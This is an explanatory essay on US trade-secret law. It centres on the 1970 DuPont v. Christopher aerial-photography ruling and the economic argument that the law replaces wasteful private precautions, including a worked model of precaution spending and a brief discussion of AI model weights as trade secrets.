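# DuPont v. Christopher and the argument that trade-secret law averts wasteful precautions

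## What is a trade secret, and when is it unlawful to take one?

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Typical examples are recipes, manufacturing methods and customer lists. In the United States, the owner can sue anyone who obtains the information in a way the law forbids, and in some cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges. People who obtain the same information honestly may use it as they like.

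The substitution argument holds that trade-secret law replaces private precautions (guards, roofs, encryption, limits on who may see the secret) that would cost society more than legal protection does. In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al* (1970), Judge Goldberg held for a federal appeals court that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air was an improper way to learn its owner's secret, since the law should not require the owner to roof the site. The Stanford law professor Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, made the general claim that companies in certain industries would invest too much in keeping secrets without legal protection, and that the law takes the place of some of that investment.

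If the law punishes the taking of trade secrets, owners may sensibly be able to spend less on guarding them. Whether they can, and whether the same is true for the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), depends largely on what the law protects and against whom.

### What makes information a trade secret

For example, a small company might bottle a hot sauce that gets its flavor from an unusual fermentation. The company holds its peppers at a certain temperature for some weeks and adds one ingredient partway through. Competitors don't know this process but want to learn it.

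The schedule can be a trade secret only if people in the sauce business don't generally know it. Whether the public knows it matters less. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), a model statute that nearly all US states have adopted in some form, gives the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but well known in foundries. No foundry can claim that method as a trade secret. Information that a competitor could look up in a trade journal doesn't qualify either, even if it is unfamiliar.

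Secrecy need not be total, though. The company can teach the schedule to its cooks and share it with a bottling plant that promises not to disclose it. If a second sauce maker independently discovers the same schedule and both companies keep it secret, both can own a trade secret in it.

The schedule must also be worth something because rivals lack it. The UTSA comment extends this to knowledge of what fails. If the company spent two years on fermentations that ruined the peppers, the law can protect its record of them, because that record could save a competitor the same two years.

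Finally, the company must take reasonable measures to keep the schedule secret. It might tell its cooks that the recipe is confidential, show it only to those who need it and keep visitors out of the fermentation room. The UTSA comment lists these kinds of measures. As Lemley puts it, the law requires some precautions, but not completely effective ones. Courts have not been entirely clear about why it requires any.

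A trade secret lasts only as long as all of these conditions hold, according to the USPTO's *Trade secret policy*. For example, a company that prints its fermentation schedule on the label loses trade-secret protection for that schedule.

### How a trade secret differs from a patent

The sauce company could instead try to patent its method, if the method is new and not obvious. Its application would have to describe the method well enough for a skilled person to repeat it, and the government would publish that description. In exchange, the company would get a monopoly lasting 20 years from the filing date (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2025*, 2025). After that, anyone could use the method.

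A trade secret requires no application or examination, and its protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable. The information can also be fairly modest. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes summaries of US law, wrote in 1939 that a trade secret may be an improvement that "a good mechanic can make". OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, still reprints the passage as part of its own rules, in *Appendix E to §1910.1200*.

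The owner of a trade secret gives up any right against honest discovery. A patent holder can stop even a person who invented the same thing alone, but the sauce company cannot stop a rival that finds the schedule through its own experiments, or that has a laboratory analyze a bottle of the sauce and works backward from the contents to the method. Working backward in this way is called reverse engineering, and it is lawful as long as the rival got the bottle fairly, for instance by buying it in a shop. The Supreme Court compared the two kinds of protection in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), describing patent law as a "barrier" and trade-secret law as more of a "sieve".

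The Court concluded from this that an inventor with a clearly patentable invention would rarely rely on secrecy instead of a patent. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but doubted this part of the reasoning. He thought trade-secret protection, which has no time limit, could be clearly better than a patent for an inventor who plans to use the invention rather than license it.

### Two routes to liability

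A person can become liable for taking a trade secret by betraying a confidence or by using improper means.

Confidence cases usually involve people who learned the secret with the owner's permission. For example, one of the sauce company's cooks might join a competitor and start fermenting peppers on the old schedule. The cook may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but even without one, Lemley notes, the law presumes that most employees owe their employer a duty to protect such information. *Kewanee* was a dispute of this type. In 1949, Harshaw Chemical began trying to grow a synthetic crystal useful for detecting radiation. In 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it became the first to produce one 17 inches across. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then left for a new company, Bicron, which was founded in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by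 April 1970. The trial court barred them from disclosing or using 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed until the information became public or reached them from a legitimate source. The Supreme Court reinstated that judgment.

A competitor who never worked for the sauce company and never promised it anything can still take its secret unlawfully by using improper means, such as bribing a cook, tapping the telephone or posing as a health inspector. Much of this is illegal anyway, but a method can be improper without being otherwise illegal. In a passage that Goldberg quotes, the American Law Institute said that a complete list of improper means was impossible and offered the general standard that they "fall below the generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct". That standard is vague, and Lemley calls the concept of misappropriation itself ill-defined.

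Someone who buys a trade secret from the wrongdoer can also be liable. Suppose the disloyal cook sells the schedule to a supermarket chain. The chain is liable for using the schedule if it knows, or has reason to know, where the schedule came from. If it bought in good faith, it becomes liable for using the schedule after the sauce company sends it a letter explaining the facts, though a court may be more lenient if the chain had already invested in reliance on the purchase.

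### The wording of the three main texts

Courts developed these rules case by case. According to Lemley, English courts first recognized a right to sue for damages over misappropriation in 1817, and American courts in 1837. Three later texts matter most. The oldest is section 757 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (First) of Torts* (1939), which had no legal force of its own but was adopted by many state courts. The second is the UTSA, published in 1979 and amended in 1985. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*, counted 47 states that had enacted it by January 2014, some with changes. The third is section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which contains the federal definitions. Congress wrote the first of these in 1996 for criminal cases, and added the definitions of misappropriation and improper means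 in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The DTSA lets owners sue under federal law and leaves state law in place.

| | Restatement, section 757 and comments (1939) | UTSA, section 1 (1979, amended 1985) | 18 U.S.C. 1839 (as amended 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | "any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" in use in a business | "information, including a formula, pattern, compilation, program, device, method, technique, or process" | "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" |
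| Value | "an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it" | "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" | The same phrase as the UTSA |
| Owner's precautions | One of six factors for the court to weigh | "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances" | "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" |
| Wrongful acts | Disclosure or use, after discovery "by improper means" or in "breach of confidence" | Acquisition by improper means; disclosure or use after improper means or against a duty of secrecy | The same acts as the UTSA |
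| Improper means | No list in the section itself; examples in a comment | "theft, bribery, misrepresentation", breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing a breach, and "espionage through electronic or other means" | The UTSA's list, followed by a list of exclusions |

The 1939 comment confined trade secrets to things in "continuous use in the operations of the business", which left out one-off facts such as the amount of a sealed bid. The UTSA dropped that limit, so a company that has not yet sold a bottle can own a secret. The newer texts also make precautions a requirement rather than one factor among several, so an owner who took none loses. Finally, they treat wrongful acquisition as misappropriation in itself, whereas section 757 covers disclosure and use. A spy who copies the fermentation schedule therefore violates the UTSA and the federal rule even if he never discloses or uses it.

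The subtlest difference between the UTSA and the federal statute is in how they treat lawful conduct. The UTSA's official comment lists five proper ways to learn a secret: independent invention, reverse engineering, a license from the owner, observation of an item in public use or on display, and published literature. It adds that improper means could include "otherwise lawful conduct which is improper under the circumstances", and gives the flight over the chemical plant as an example. Congress put its exclusions in the statute itself, at 18 U.S.C. § 1839(6)(B), which provides that improper means do not include "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". The statute's definitions do not explain "lawful". If it covers whatever no other law prohibits, a flight in public airspace might be allowed. If conduct that offends commercial morality is already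 unlawful for this purpose, the federal rule and the UTSA comment have much the same effect.

### What a court can do about it

An owner usually first wants an injunction, a court order to stop using or revealing the secret. Under the UTSA, it should last only as long as the wrongdoer's unfair head start. If a competitor steals the sauce company's schedule and a third firm later works it out from a bottle bought in a shop, the thief can ask the court to lift the order once that head start has run out, because by then every firm that could profit from the schedule has it. Courts may also refuse an injunction that would hurt outsiders. The comment in WIPO's text describes a 1967 New York case in which the judge refused to stop a misappropriator from supplying the US military with a weapons control system for aircraft, because an injunction would have endangered personnel in Vietnam.

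Section 1836 of the U.S. Code allows damages for the owner's actual loss, plus any gain to the wrongdoer not counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can set a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, plus the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order officers to seize property before the accused learns of the case, to keep a secret from spreading. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

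The criminal provisions are harsher. Under section 1832 of the U.S. Code, an individual who steals a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to 10 years in prison. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, where the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual convicted under that section faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An organization can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided, whichever is greater.

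### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine the result of the model's calculations. They are stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the same model without paying for the research, data and computing that went into training, while the owner still has the original file. Developers that keep their weights closed let customers send requests to the model and receive answers, but do not hand over the files. Closed weights fit the definitions of a trade secret well because they are technical information, competitors do not have them and would profit if they did, and the developer restricts access. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, considers them "very likely core AI trade secrets". The legal blog Written Description, in *Common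 Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), answers the question of whether weights are trade secrets with "Potentially", and points out that OpenAI has published the weights of its open model, which are therefore no longer secret, but not those of its other ChatGPT models. For closed weights, the blog gives several reasons to prefer secrecy to a patent, chiefly that weights are easy to keep secret, but also that a patent application can become public within 18 months and that infringement would be hard to detect. A developer may believe it owns a trade secret, but Hattingh observes that this is often confirmed only when the parties argue the question in court.

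## What happened in DuPont v. Christopher, and what did the court decide?

In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol. The facts come from Goldberg (1970), in *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher*, and most are DuPont's own account. The company said it had developed its process through long and expensive research, had not patented it, and had taken special precautions to keep it secret. The finished plant would have hidden much of the process, but during construction anyone directly above the site could see parts of it.

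On March 19, two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, circled the site in an airplane and took sixteen photographs, which went to a client they never named. DuPont employees noticed the plane, and by that afternoon the company had identified the photographers. It traced them through the plane's identification numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret's Out* (1999). DuPont contacted the Christophers the same day and asked who had hired them. They refused to answer because the client wanted to remain anonymous.

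DuPont then sued the Christophers. It claimed that a skilled person could work out the secret process from the photographs, and it asked for damages and for court orders barring the Christophers from circulating the photographs or taking more. DuPont had detected the flight within hours, but that did not enable it to recover the photographs or learn who had them.

### An appeal before any trial

The Christophers asked the trial court to dismiss the case, mainly on the ground that DuPont had failed to state a claim, meaning that the law would give it no remedy even if everything it alleged were true. They also asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. At a hearing on June 5, 1969, the judge denied both requests and ordered the Christophers to name their client. The judge then allowed an interlocutory appeal on the single question of whether DuPont had stated a claim, while the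 rest of the case waited.

On July 20, 1970, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that DuPont's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. Courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true at this stage, so the judges did not decide whether the Christophers had actually taken a trade secret. No court had yet found that the methanol process was secret, that the photographs revealed it, or that DuPont had guarded it well.

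Goldberg sometimes wrote as if these points were settled, saying for example that DuPont "was making reasonable efforts to preserve its secrecy". But the opinion never describes those efforts. In a law-journal note from the same year, *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, Winfrey (1970) guessed that they consisted of fences or similar barriers, since the process could be seen only from the air. Winfrey also observed that whether precautions are reasonable is a question of fact, which would normally be decided at trial.

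Goldberg called the expense of putting a roof over the site "enormous", but he gave no figure and cited no evidence. For a chemical plant under construction, that is probably a safe guess. Whether it is correct is fairly important, because economists later used the case as their example of a wasteful precaution that the law makes unnecessary.

The Fifth Circuit also had to predict how a Texas court would rule. Federal courts apply state law when they hear disputes between parties from different states, and no Texas court had considered aerial photography of a competitor's plant.

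### Goldberg's reasoning

The Christophers said they had done nothing wrong because they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, betrayed no confidence and deceived nobody. They argued that taking a trade secret was unlawful only if it involved trespass, some other illegal act or a breach of confidence.

Goldberg conceded that every earlier case had involved at least one of these, but he did not think that Texas law limited liability to such cases. In *Hyde Corporation v. Huffines* (1958), the Texas Supreme Court had adopted section 757 of the *Restatement*, which lists discovery by "improper means" and breach of confidence as separate grounds for liability. If liability always required a breach of confidence, the "improper means" ground would be redundant.

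An earlier Texas decision, *Furr's Inc. v. United Specialty Advertising Co.* (1960), seemed to support the Christophers. In it, a state appeals court had written that a claimant must show a breach of confidence. Goldberg answered that the facts were too different for this to matter. *Furr's* concerned an advertising scheme that the public already knew and that its owner had explained to the defendant while trying to sell it. Nobody had accused the defendant of discovering the scheme improperly, so the Texas court had no reason to consider how the law should treat such an accusation.

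The remaining question was whether aerial photography was improper. Goldberg wrote that a competitor may buy the finished product and reverse engineer the process, or discover the process through its own research. It may not avoid this work by taking the process without permission while the owner is taking reasonable precautions. More broadly, he wrote that learning a process without researching it independently is improper unless the owner disclosed it freely or guarded it carelessly.

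Read literally, that sentence would apply even if a gust of wind carried a diagram over DuPont's fence and a rival's engineer picked it up. DuPont would not have revealed the diagram voluntarily and may have been careful with it, and the engineer would have spent nothing on research. Goldberg probably did not mean to go so far, because he soon added limits. He denied that the law protects everything out of plain view or forbids all information obtained with optical equipment. Competitors need "breathing room" to observe each other. They can check each other's prices and examine each other's products for quality, components and methods of manufacture.

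The court also limited the precautions that owners must take. They may have to build "ordinary fences and roofs", but not "an impenetrable fortress", and they need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage now available". The court said a roof over the unfinished plant would have been an "enormous expense to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick".

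The flight does not fit this description very well. DuPont detected it the same day, and a company's head of security might think of a trick that would occur to a schoolboy. That leaves the argument that DuPont could not have prevented the flight at a reasonable cost. Goldberg considered only one defense, a roof over the whole plant. He did not ask whether DuPont could have hung screens over the most revealing equipment or installed that equipment last. Perhaps neither was practical, but the Christophers could have raised such alternatives at a trial.

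Goldberg did not decide whether the Christophers had violated any federal aviation regulation, because he had already found aerial photography improper "from whatever altitude". The flight could be legal under those rules and still be an improper way to learn a trade secret.

### Morality and cost

Goldberg argued from both morality and cost. On morality, he quoted the Texas Supreme Court's remark that the law tends to enforce "higher standards of commercial morality", and he refused to accept "the law of the jungle" in business. He wrote that a company should not have to take unreasonable precautions to stop someone from doing "that which he ought not do in the first place". On cost, he wrote that tolerance for spying must end when defenses against it, such as the roof, become so expensive that "the spirit of inventiveness is dampened".

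Goldberg needed both arguments, because morality alone does not produce his rule. If an ordinary fence would have hidden the methanol process and DuPont had not built one, spying on the plant might have been just as devious. But DuPont would probably have lost, because Goldberg expected owners to take ordinary precautions.

Cost alone doesn't make a method improper either. Lemley points out that a company can cheaply reverse engineer a rival's chemical, or learn a rival's prices by walking through its store, and that the rival would have to spend a lot to prevent this. Both methods are clearly legal, but they would be as improper as the flight if the only test were whether a method is cheap to use and expensive to prevent.

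Goldberg closes by combining the two in a rule that forbids taking a trade secret "through deviousness" when "countervailing defenses are not reasonably available". The rule applies only if the taker behaved badly and the owner had no sensible way to stop it.

A 2010 blog post, *When a School Boy's Trick Meets Strangers in a Train*, calls this combination puzzling. It asks why two photographers who had never dealt with DuPont should bear a duty because blocking the view was not worth DuPont's money. I think the puzzle mostly goes away once we consider the elements of a trade-secret claim separately.

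DuPont did not forfeit its secret by leaving the site open, because owners have to take only reasonable measures and a roof would have been too expensive to require. That expense does not explain why the photographers did wrong, and Goldberg relied on commercial morality for that part of the decision.

The court's reliance on "commercial morality" is the weaker part of the opinion. Lemley objects that the phrase has little content of its own, so judges must look elsewhere to decide which conduct is immoral. He also thinks that weighing the cost of protection against the cost of espionage is a standard, but one that would be hard for companies to predict and for courts to apply. According to Lemley, the law professor Robert Bone goes further, arguing that ordinary contract and tort law can serve most of the useful purposes of trade-secret law, and that trade-secret law is unjustified where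 it reaches beyond them, as it did against the Christophers.

### How later writers changed the story

Several well-known accounts differ from the opinion in ways that make the case look tidier than it was.

Judge Posner discussed *DuPont v. Christopher* in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a dispute over drawings of printing-press parts. He wrote that the photographer took the pictures "while not flying directly overhead and hence not trespassing", but Judge Goldberg, who wrote the *DuPont* opinion, said that the Christophers "deliberately flew over the DuPont plant". Posner also described the plant as a competitor's, although the Christophers were photographers who did not compete with DuPont.

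The same year, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) published an economic analysis of trade-secret law. Its Spanish translation, *Algunos Principios Económicos sobre el Derecho del Secreto comercial*, states that a competitor of DuPont hired a pilot to photograph the plant, and that the court held the competitor to have violated DuPont's rights. Goldberg did not know who the client was, and wrote only that the client "may be planning" to make methanol by DuPont's process. A competitor is the most likely client, since few other people would pay for such pictures, but the client was not a defendant. The change makes an economic argument easier to follow, because it involves two rival firms, one deciding whether to build a roof and the other whether to rent a plane.

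The appeals court allowed DuPont's suit to continue and declined to decide whether the photographers' flight was legal. Lemley incorrectly writes that the court found the photographers liable and acknowledged that they had broken no law. Both the trial court and the appeals court sided with DuPont, but the 2010 blog post reports that the trial court dismissed the claim and that the appeals court overruled the dismissal.

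None of these writers reports how the dispute ended. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court for proceedings on the merits and refused a rehearing on August 25, 1970. The Supreme Court did not take up the case, though Quimbee's *E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*, a summary for law students, lists a Supreme Court citation from 1971. The Los Angeles Times, retelling the story three decades later, gives no verdict, settlement or name for the client. The case is therefore good evidence of what one court thought the law should require, but not of what legal protection was worth to DuPont, which may never have learned who had the photographs.

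### What became of the rule

The UTSA's drafters brought the ruling to a much wider audience by using the flight as an example in their official comment. They meant the act to codify the basic principles that courts had already developed, as the introduction in WIPO's copy explains, so a federal court's prediction about Texas law became part of the guidance for nearly every state. The example is in the comment, not in the act's definition of improper means. Judges often consult such comments but are not bound to follow them.

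In 1986 the Supreme Court considered similar photographs in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was investigating possible violations of the Clean Air Act at a Dow plant. According to ELR's *Dow Chem. Co. v. United States* (1986), a summary in an environmental-law reporter, Dow refused a second inspection, and the agency hired a commercial aerial photographer instead of seeking a search warrant. People on the ground could not see the facility. Dow sued, arguing that the photography was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment and a misappropriation of trade secrets, according to the trial judge's opinion in *Dow Chemical Co. v. U. S., by and Through Gorsuch* (Harvey, 1982).

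Dow won in the trial court but lost on appeal and in the US Supreme Court. The Court accepted that state trade-secret law might forbid Dow's competitors from taking the same pictures, but held this irrelevant because state rules on unfair competition do not define what counts as a search under the Constitution. The decision therefore left *Christopher* intact, and a photograph that would be improper if a rival ordered it can be lawful when a regulator does. The Court added that "Governments do not generally seek to appropriate trade secrets of the private sector". That is a fair description of the EPA, but it is not true of every government, and ten years later Congress made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

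Technology may have weakened the ruling more than the courts have. In 2008, Lemley doubted that it would be illegal to look at satellite photographs of the same plant on Google Earth. He noted that others had questioned whether courts would still decide *Christopher* the same way, and attributed this to changed expectations of privacy, not to any change in how trade-secret law treats strangers.

Both of Goldberg's arguments are weaker when a competitor uses a public satellite map. Looking at such a map is not devious in the way that hiring a plane to circle a rival's plant is, and a company that knows satellites will photograph its site can plan for it. A roof may still be as expensive, but the owner can no longer call the view from above unexpected. The ruling seems easier to defend when a competitor arranges the spying itself, for example by sending a drone over a building site on the day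 workers install the key equipment.

The federal DTSA raises a different difficulty because it excludes "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means. The Christophers could have based their whole defense on that exclusion. The aviation rules that Goldberg set aside would then become central, because a flight that broke them would not be lawful even in the narrowest sense.

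DuPont would have had two reasonable replies. The same statute lists "espionage through electronic or other means" as improper, and Goldberg called the flight espionage. The exclusion also names reverse engineering and independent derivation before "any other lawful means," so a court could conclude that Congress meant only similar methods, in which the competitor does its own work. But the word "any" is broad, and the UTSA comment had warned for decades that lawful conduct could be improper, so Congress could have preserved that possibility in the exclusion if it had wanted to.

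The wording therefore gives a defendant a better argument under the DTSA than the Christophers had in Texas, though it might not succeed. The difference may be small in practice, because an owner in DuPont's position could still bring a state claim alongside the federal one and rely on the UTSA comment for the state claim.

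## How does the economic argument for the ruling work?

Economists took up Goldberg's argument about cost and mostly set aside his argument about morality. In *The Law and Economics of Rights in Valuable Information* (1980), the law professor Edmund Kitch read the ruling as preventing wasteful expenditure. The Supreme Court had touched on a similar idea in *Kewanee*, where it warned that inventors without legal protection would have to tighten their security (cited in Chally, *The Law of Trade Secrets*, 2004).

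Few economists followed this up. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, called the law of trade secrets "a neglected orphan in economic analysis" and named Kitch as an exception. Their twelve-page paper includes a small model of how much an owner will spend on secrecy.

The reasoning resembles the usual economic account of ordinary theft. Somebody still rides a stolen bicycle, so the transfer alone doesn't leave society with one fewer. Society does lose what owners spend on locks and thieves spend on bolt cutters, because neither produces another bicycle. A law against theft lets both sides spend less.

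### What an owner chooses to spend

Friedman and colleagues consider a firm that can lose its secret in two ways. One is theft, which in their model includes any other breach of ordinary law, such as a broken contract. The other is accident or reverse engineering, for which the law offers no remedy. The firm wants to make the following total as small as possible:

L* = [p(x)(1 − q(y)) + q(y)(1 − p(x)) + q(y)p(x)]L + x + y

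- L is what the firm loses if the secret gets out.
- x is what the firm spends to prevent theft, and p(x) is the chance of theft at that level of spending.
- y is what the firm spends to prevent accidents and reverse engineering, and q(y) is the chance of losing the secret in one of those ways.
- L* is the firm's expected loss plus everything it spends on prevention.

The three terms in the square brackets are the chances of losing the secret only by theft, only by accident or reverse engineering, and both ways. They add up to p + q − pq, the chance that the secret gets out at all. A firm that loses its secret both ways loses L only once.

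To keep the problem simple, Friedman and colleagues assume that the firm sells one unit at a fixed price and cost, and that each extra dollar of prevention achieves less than the one before. The firm then minimizes L* by satisfying two conditions:

p_x(1 − q)L + 1 = 0

q_y(1 − p)L + 1 = 0

Here p_x is the change in the chance of theft when the firm spends one more dollar on preventing it. It is negative because more guards mean fewer thefts. Under the first condition, the firm should keep spending until its last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. The factor (1 − q) appears because preventing a theft helps only if the secret would otherwise have survived. The second condition is the same rule for y. Under both conditions, a firm spends more when its secret is more valuable or precautions work better.

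A law that punishes theft should lead owners to take fewer precautions. The penalty deters some would-be thieves, so theft is less likely and extra guards would prevent fewer thefts.

Friedman and colleagues add that trade-secret law also reduces spending on precautions because it permits reverse engineering. A firm is more likely to lose its secret this way than it would be if the law forbade reverse engineering too, so it has less reason to pay for protection against theft, such as a night watchman.

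### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a secret is worth $100 million to its owner and nobody can reverse engineer it, so L = $100 million and q = 0. Let the chance of theft be p = a·e^(−0.1x), where x is the owner's spending on precautions in millions of dollars and a is the chance of theft if the owner spends nothing. Each extra million removes about a tenth of the remaining chance. Suppose a is 0.5 without legal protection and 0.2 with it.

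The first condition becomes 10p = 1, so the owner spends until the chance of theft is 10%. Reaching 10% costs $16.1 million without the law, when the chance starts at 50%, but $6.9 million with the law, when it starts at 20%. The law therefore saves $9.2 million in precautions without changing the final chance of theft.

The owner stops spending on precautions when another million dollars would reduce the expected loss by only a million dollars. For a $100 million secret, this is when another million would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. Since each million removes about a tenth of the remaining chance, the owner stops when the chance is 10%, however high it was at first.

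The result for theft changes under a different assumption about how well precautions work. With p = a/(1 + 0.1x), early spending works about as well as before, but later spending is less effective.

| How precautions work | Spending without the law | Spending with the law | Chance of theft without the law | Chance of theft with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = a·e^(−0.1x) | $16.1m | $6.9m | 10% | 10% |
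| p = a/(1 + 0.1x) | $12.4m | $4.1m | 22% | 14% |

Owners save a lot on precautions in both rows, but theft falls only in the second. So if a country strengthens its trade-secret law and thefts continue at the old rate, the law may still have worked, because its entire benefit could be what owners no longer spend on precautions.

The saving depends on the law cutting the chance of theft by the same proportion at every level of spending, as it does in both rows. That proportional cut makes each extra guard less useful. If the law instead cut the chance by five percentage points however much the owner spent, an extra guard would prevent as many thefts as it would without the law, and the owner would have no reason to spend less.

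The same example shows how reverse engineering affects spending on precautions against theft. Suppose a rival has an even chance of working out the secret lawfully (q = 0.5). Under the first row's assumption, the owner now spends $9.2 million without the law and nothing with it.

### The roof and the airplane

Friedman and colleagues consider *Christopher* a sensible decision. Without legal protection, a firm in DuPont's position might spend too much on roofing its building sites, while its competitor would spend money on an airplane and a pilot. If the law makes the competitor liable, neither firm has a reason to spend this money, and society saves both costs.

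They contrast this with accidental loss, where they think the owner should bear the cost. A firm can watch its own papers fairly cheaply, but its competitors would have to check everything they receive in case somebody had mislaid it. With deliberate spying, the competitor can prevent the harm more cheaply than the owner can. The roof is expensive, while the competitor saves money by not flying the airplane.

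Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, also defends trade-secret law mainly on the ground that it reduces spending on guarding secrets and on trying to take them. The usual defense of patents, by contrast, depends mainly on encouraging invention.

The law can save DuPont the cost of a roof, however, only if DuPont would otherwise have built one. Suppose again that the secret is worth $100 million and that, without the law, there is an even chance that someone will photograph the site. A roof that blocks every photograph is then worth up to $50 million to DuPont. If the roof costs $30 million, DuPont builds it when the law offers no protection, and the ruling saves $30 million. If it costs $80 million, DuPont leaves the site open either way, and the ruling saves only the price of the flight and whatever DuPont might have spent on cheaper measures.

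Goldberg called the expense of a roof "enormous," which helps to show that the law should not have required DuPont to build one. But it also weakens the claim that the ruling saved DuPont the money. If a precaution costs too much for anyone to buy, the owner either accepts the risk or, as Goldberg feared, doesn't develop the process at all. The savings are largest for precautions that are expensive but still worth buying.

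### How much of the saving comes from trade-secret law?

Landes and Posner returned to the subject in 2003 in *The Economics of Trade Secrecy Law*, a chapter of their book *The Economic Structure of Intellectual Property Law*. Risch quotes their claim that "there is no law of trade secrets". They meant that owners who win trade-secret cases mostly rely on some other wrong, such as trespass or breach of contract, that would be unlawful even if no secret were involved.

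Friedman and colleagues had already made this claim in a more qualified form in their 1991 paper, where they treated *Christopher* as the exception. Because the court relied on neither trespass nor a broken contract, they concluded that the right at stake had to be a right in the secret itself. They also acknowledged that courts consider a secret's commercial value when setting damages, even if the wrong was an ordinary one.

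Burglary and contract law would let the sauce company do without some of its locks even if there were no trade-secret law. The substitution argument therefore supports trade-secret law only to the extent that it adds to the savings from those laws. Landes and Posner think these further savings would come mainly from unusual cases like DuPont's. Risch thinks trade-secret law adds more than that, and argues that having a separate law of trade secrets is more efficient than relying on ordinary law alone.

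### What the formula leaves out

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their model. The main one is that L is the owner's loss, not society's. If a competitor learns the sauce company's schedule, the company loses sales, but the competitor benefits from using it and customers may get cheaper sauce. These gains offset part of the company's loss, so a law that lowers L* does not necessarily make society better off. L also leaves out any harm a theft does to people other than the owner.

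The thief of a secret can therefore do some good by breaking the owner's monopoly on the information, which a bicycle thief does not. But firms have less reason to invent if they expect others to take the results. Friedman and colleagues point out that if these two effects cancel out, the usual analysis of theft applies, and only the costs of the roof and the airplane matter. They do not show that the effects cancel out, though their verdict on *Christopher* depends on the two being at least roughly equal.

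They also admit that law and precautions could be complements, so that stronger law would lead owners to spend more on precautions. They think this is unlikely because a firm can do a lot to prevent theft without any law, such as vetting employees or improving security, and will do less of it if thieves face penalties. That reason nearly restates the claim that law replaces precautions. Stronger law might instead lead owners to spend more on detecting theft, since an owner can't sue a thief it can't identify, and DuPont was able to sue because its employees noticed the plane.

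A variation on the worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose courts can punish thieves only when the owner's cameras and records identify them. An owner with no security then has a 50% chance of theft with or without the law, but the law makes each dollar of security a stronger deterrent. Let the chance of theft be p = 0.5·e^(−kx), where x is security spending in millions of dollars, and let the law raise k from 0.03 to 0.05. The owner then spends $18.3 million instead of $13.5 million, and the chance of theft falls from 33% to 20%. The law makes the owner better off without reducing spending on precautions.

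Even if the owner spends less on preventing theft (x), it may spend more on preventing reverse engineering (y). Suppose the law cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 20%. The owner is now more likely to have a secret left for someone to reverse engineer, so the amount at stake in the second condition, (1 − p)L, rises from $50 million to $80 million. The owner may then make its product harder to analyze. Friedman and colleagues accept that, because of this extra spending, L* might be no lower than under a law that also forbade reverse engineering. The formula also omits the cost of lawyers and courts, which a full account would subtract from the saving.

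Friedman and colleagues call their analysis tentative and speculative, and suggest only that trade-secret law may be surprisingly efficient. In the opening article of the same journal issue, *An Introduction to the Law and Economics of Intellectual Property*, Besen and Raskind (1991) described themselves as "less sanguine" about the efficiency of intellectual property law and said that only more empirical work could show who was right. Fourteen years later, Posner (2005) wrote in *Intellectual Property* that economists did not know whether the existing system of intellectual property rights, taken as a whole, did more good than harm.

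Chally thinks efficiency is the right goal but that courts have often missed it by trying to enforce commercial morality, so he thinks they should drop the moral half of the reasoning. He faults the 1991 paper for not discussing this problem.

### Why reverse engineering stays legal

If courts did drop it, they would face Lemley's question more directly. He asks why reverse engineering is legal when it can also be cheap to do and expensive to prevent.

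Friedman and colleagues give two kinds of answer. The first is that every firm that produces information also uses information produced by others. A sauce maker wants to keep its own methods secret but also to learn from tasting its rivals' sauces. If firms had to agree on a rule before they knew who would have the valuable secrets, they would want some protection and some access. The law provides both by forbidding only the methods that provoke the most expensive defenses.

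Their example of an expensive defense involves a sauce company that can't rely on its employees' promises. If courts refused to enforce those promises, the company might divide the work among more cooks so that each knew less. It might also hire relatives, who could be worse cooks but would be more loyal, or at least easier for the family to punish. Either way, the company would run its kitchen badly to keep its secret. Such costs may matter more than the cost of roofs and fences, although they never appear in a security budget. The law doesn't eliminate them, however. Lichtman (2004) observes in *How the Law Responds to Self-Help* that firms routinely divide sensitive information among employees even though they can also use trade-secret law.

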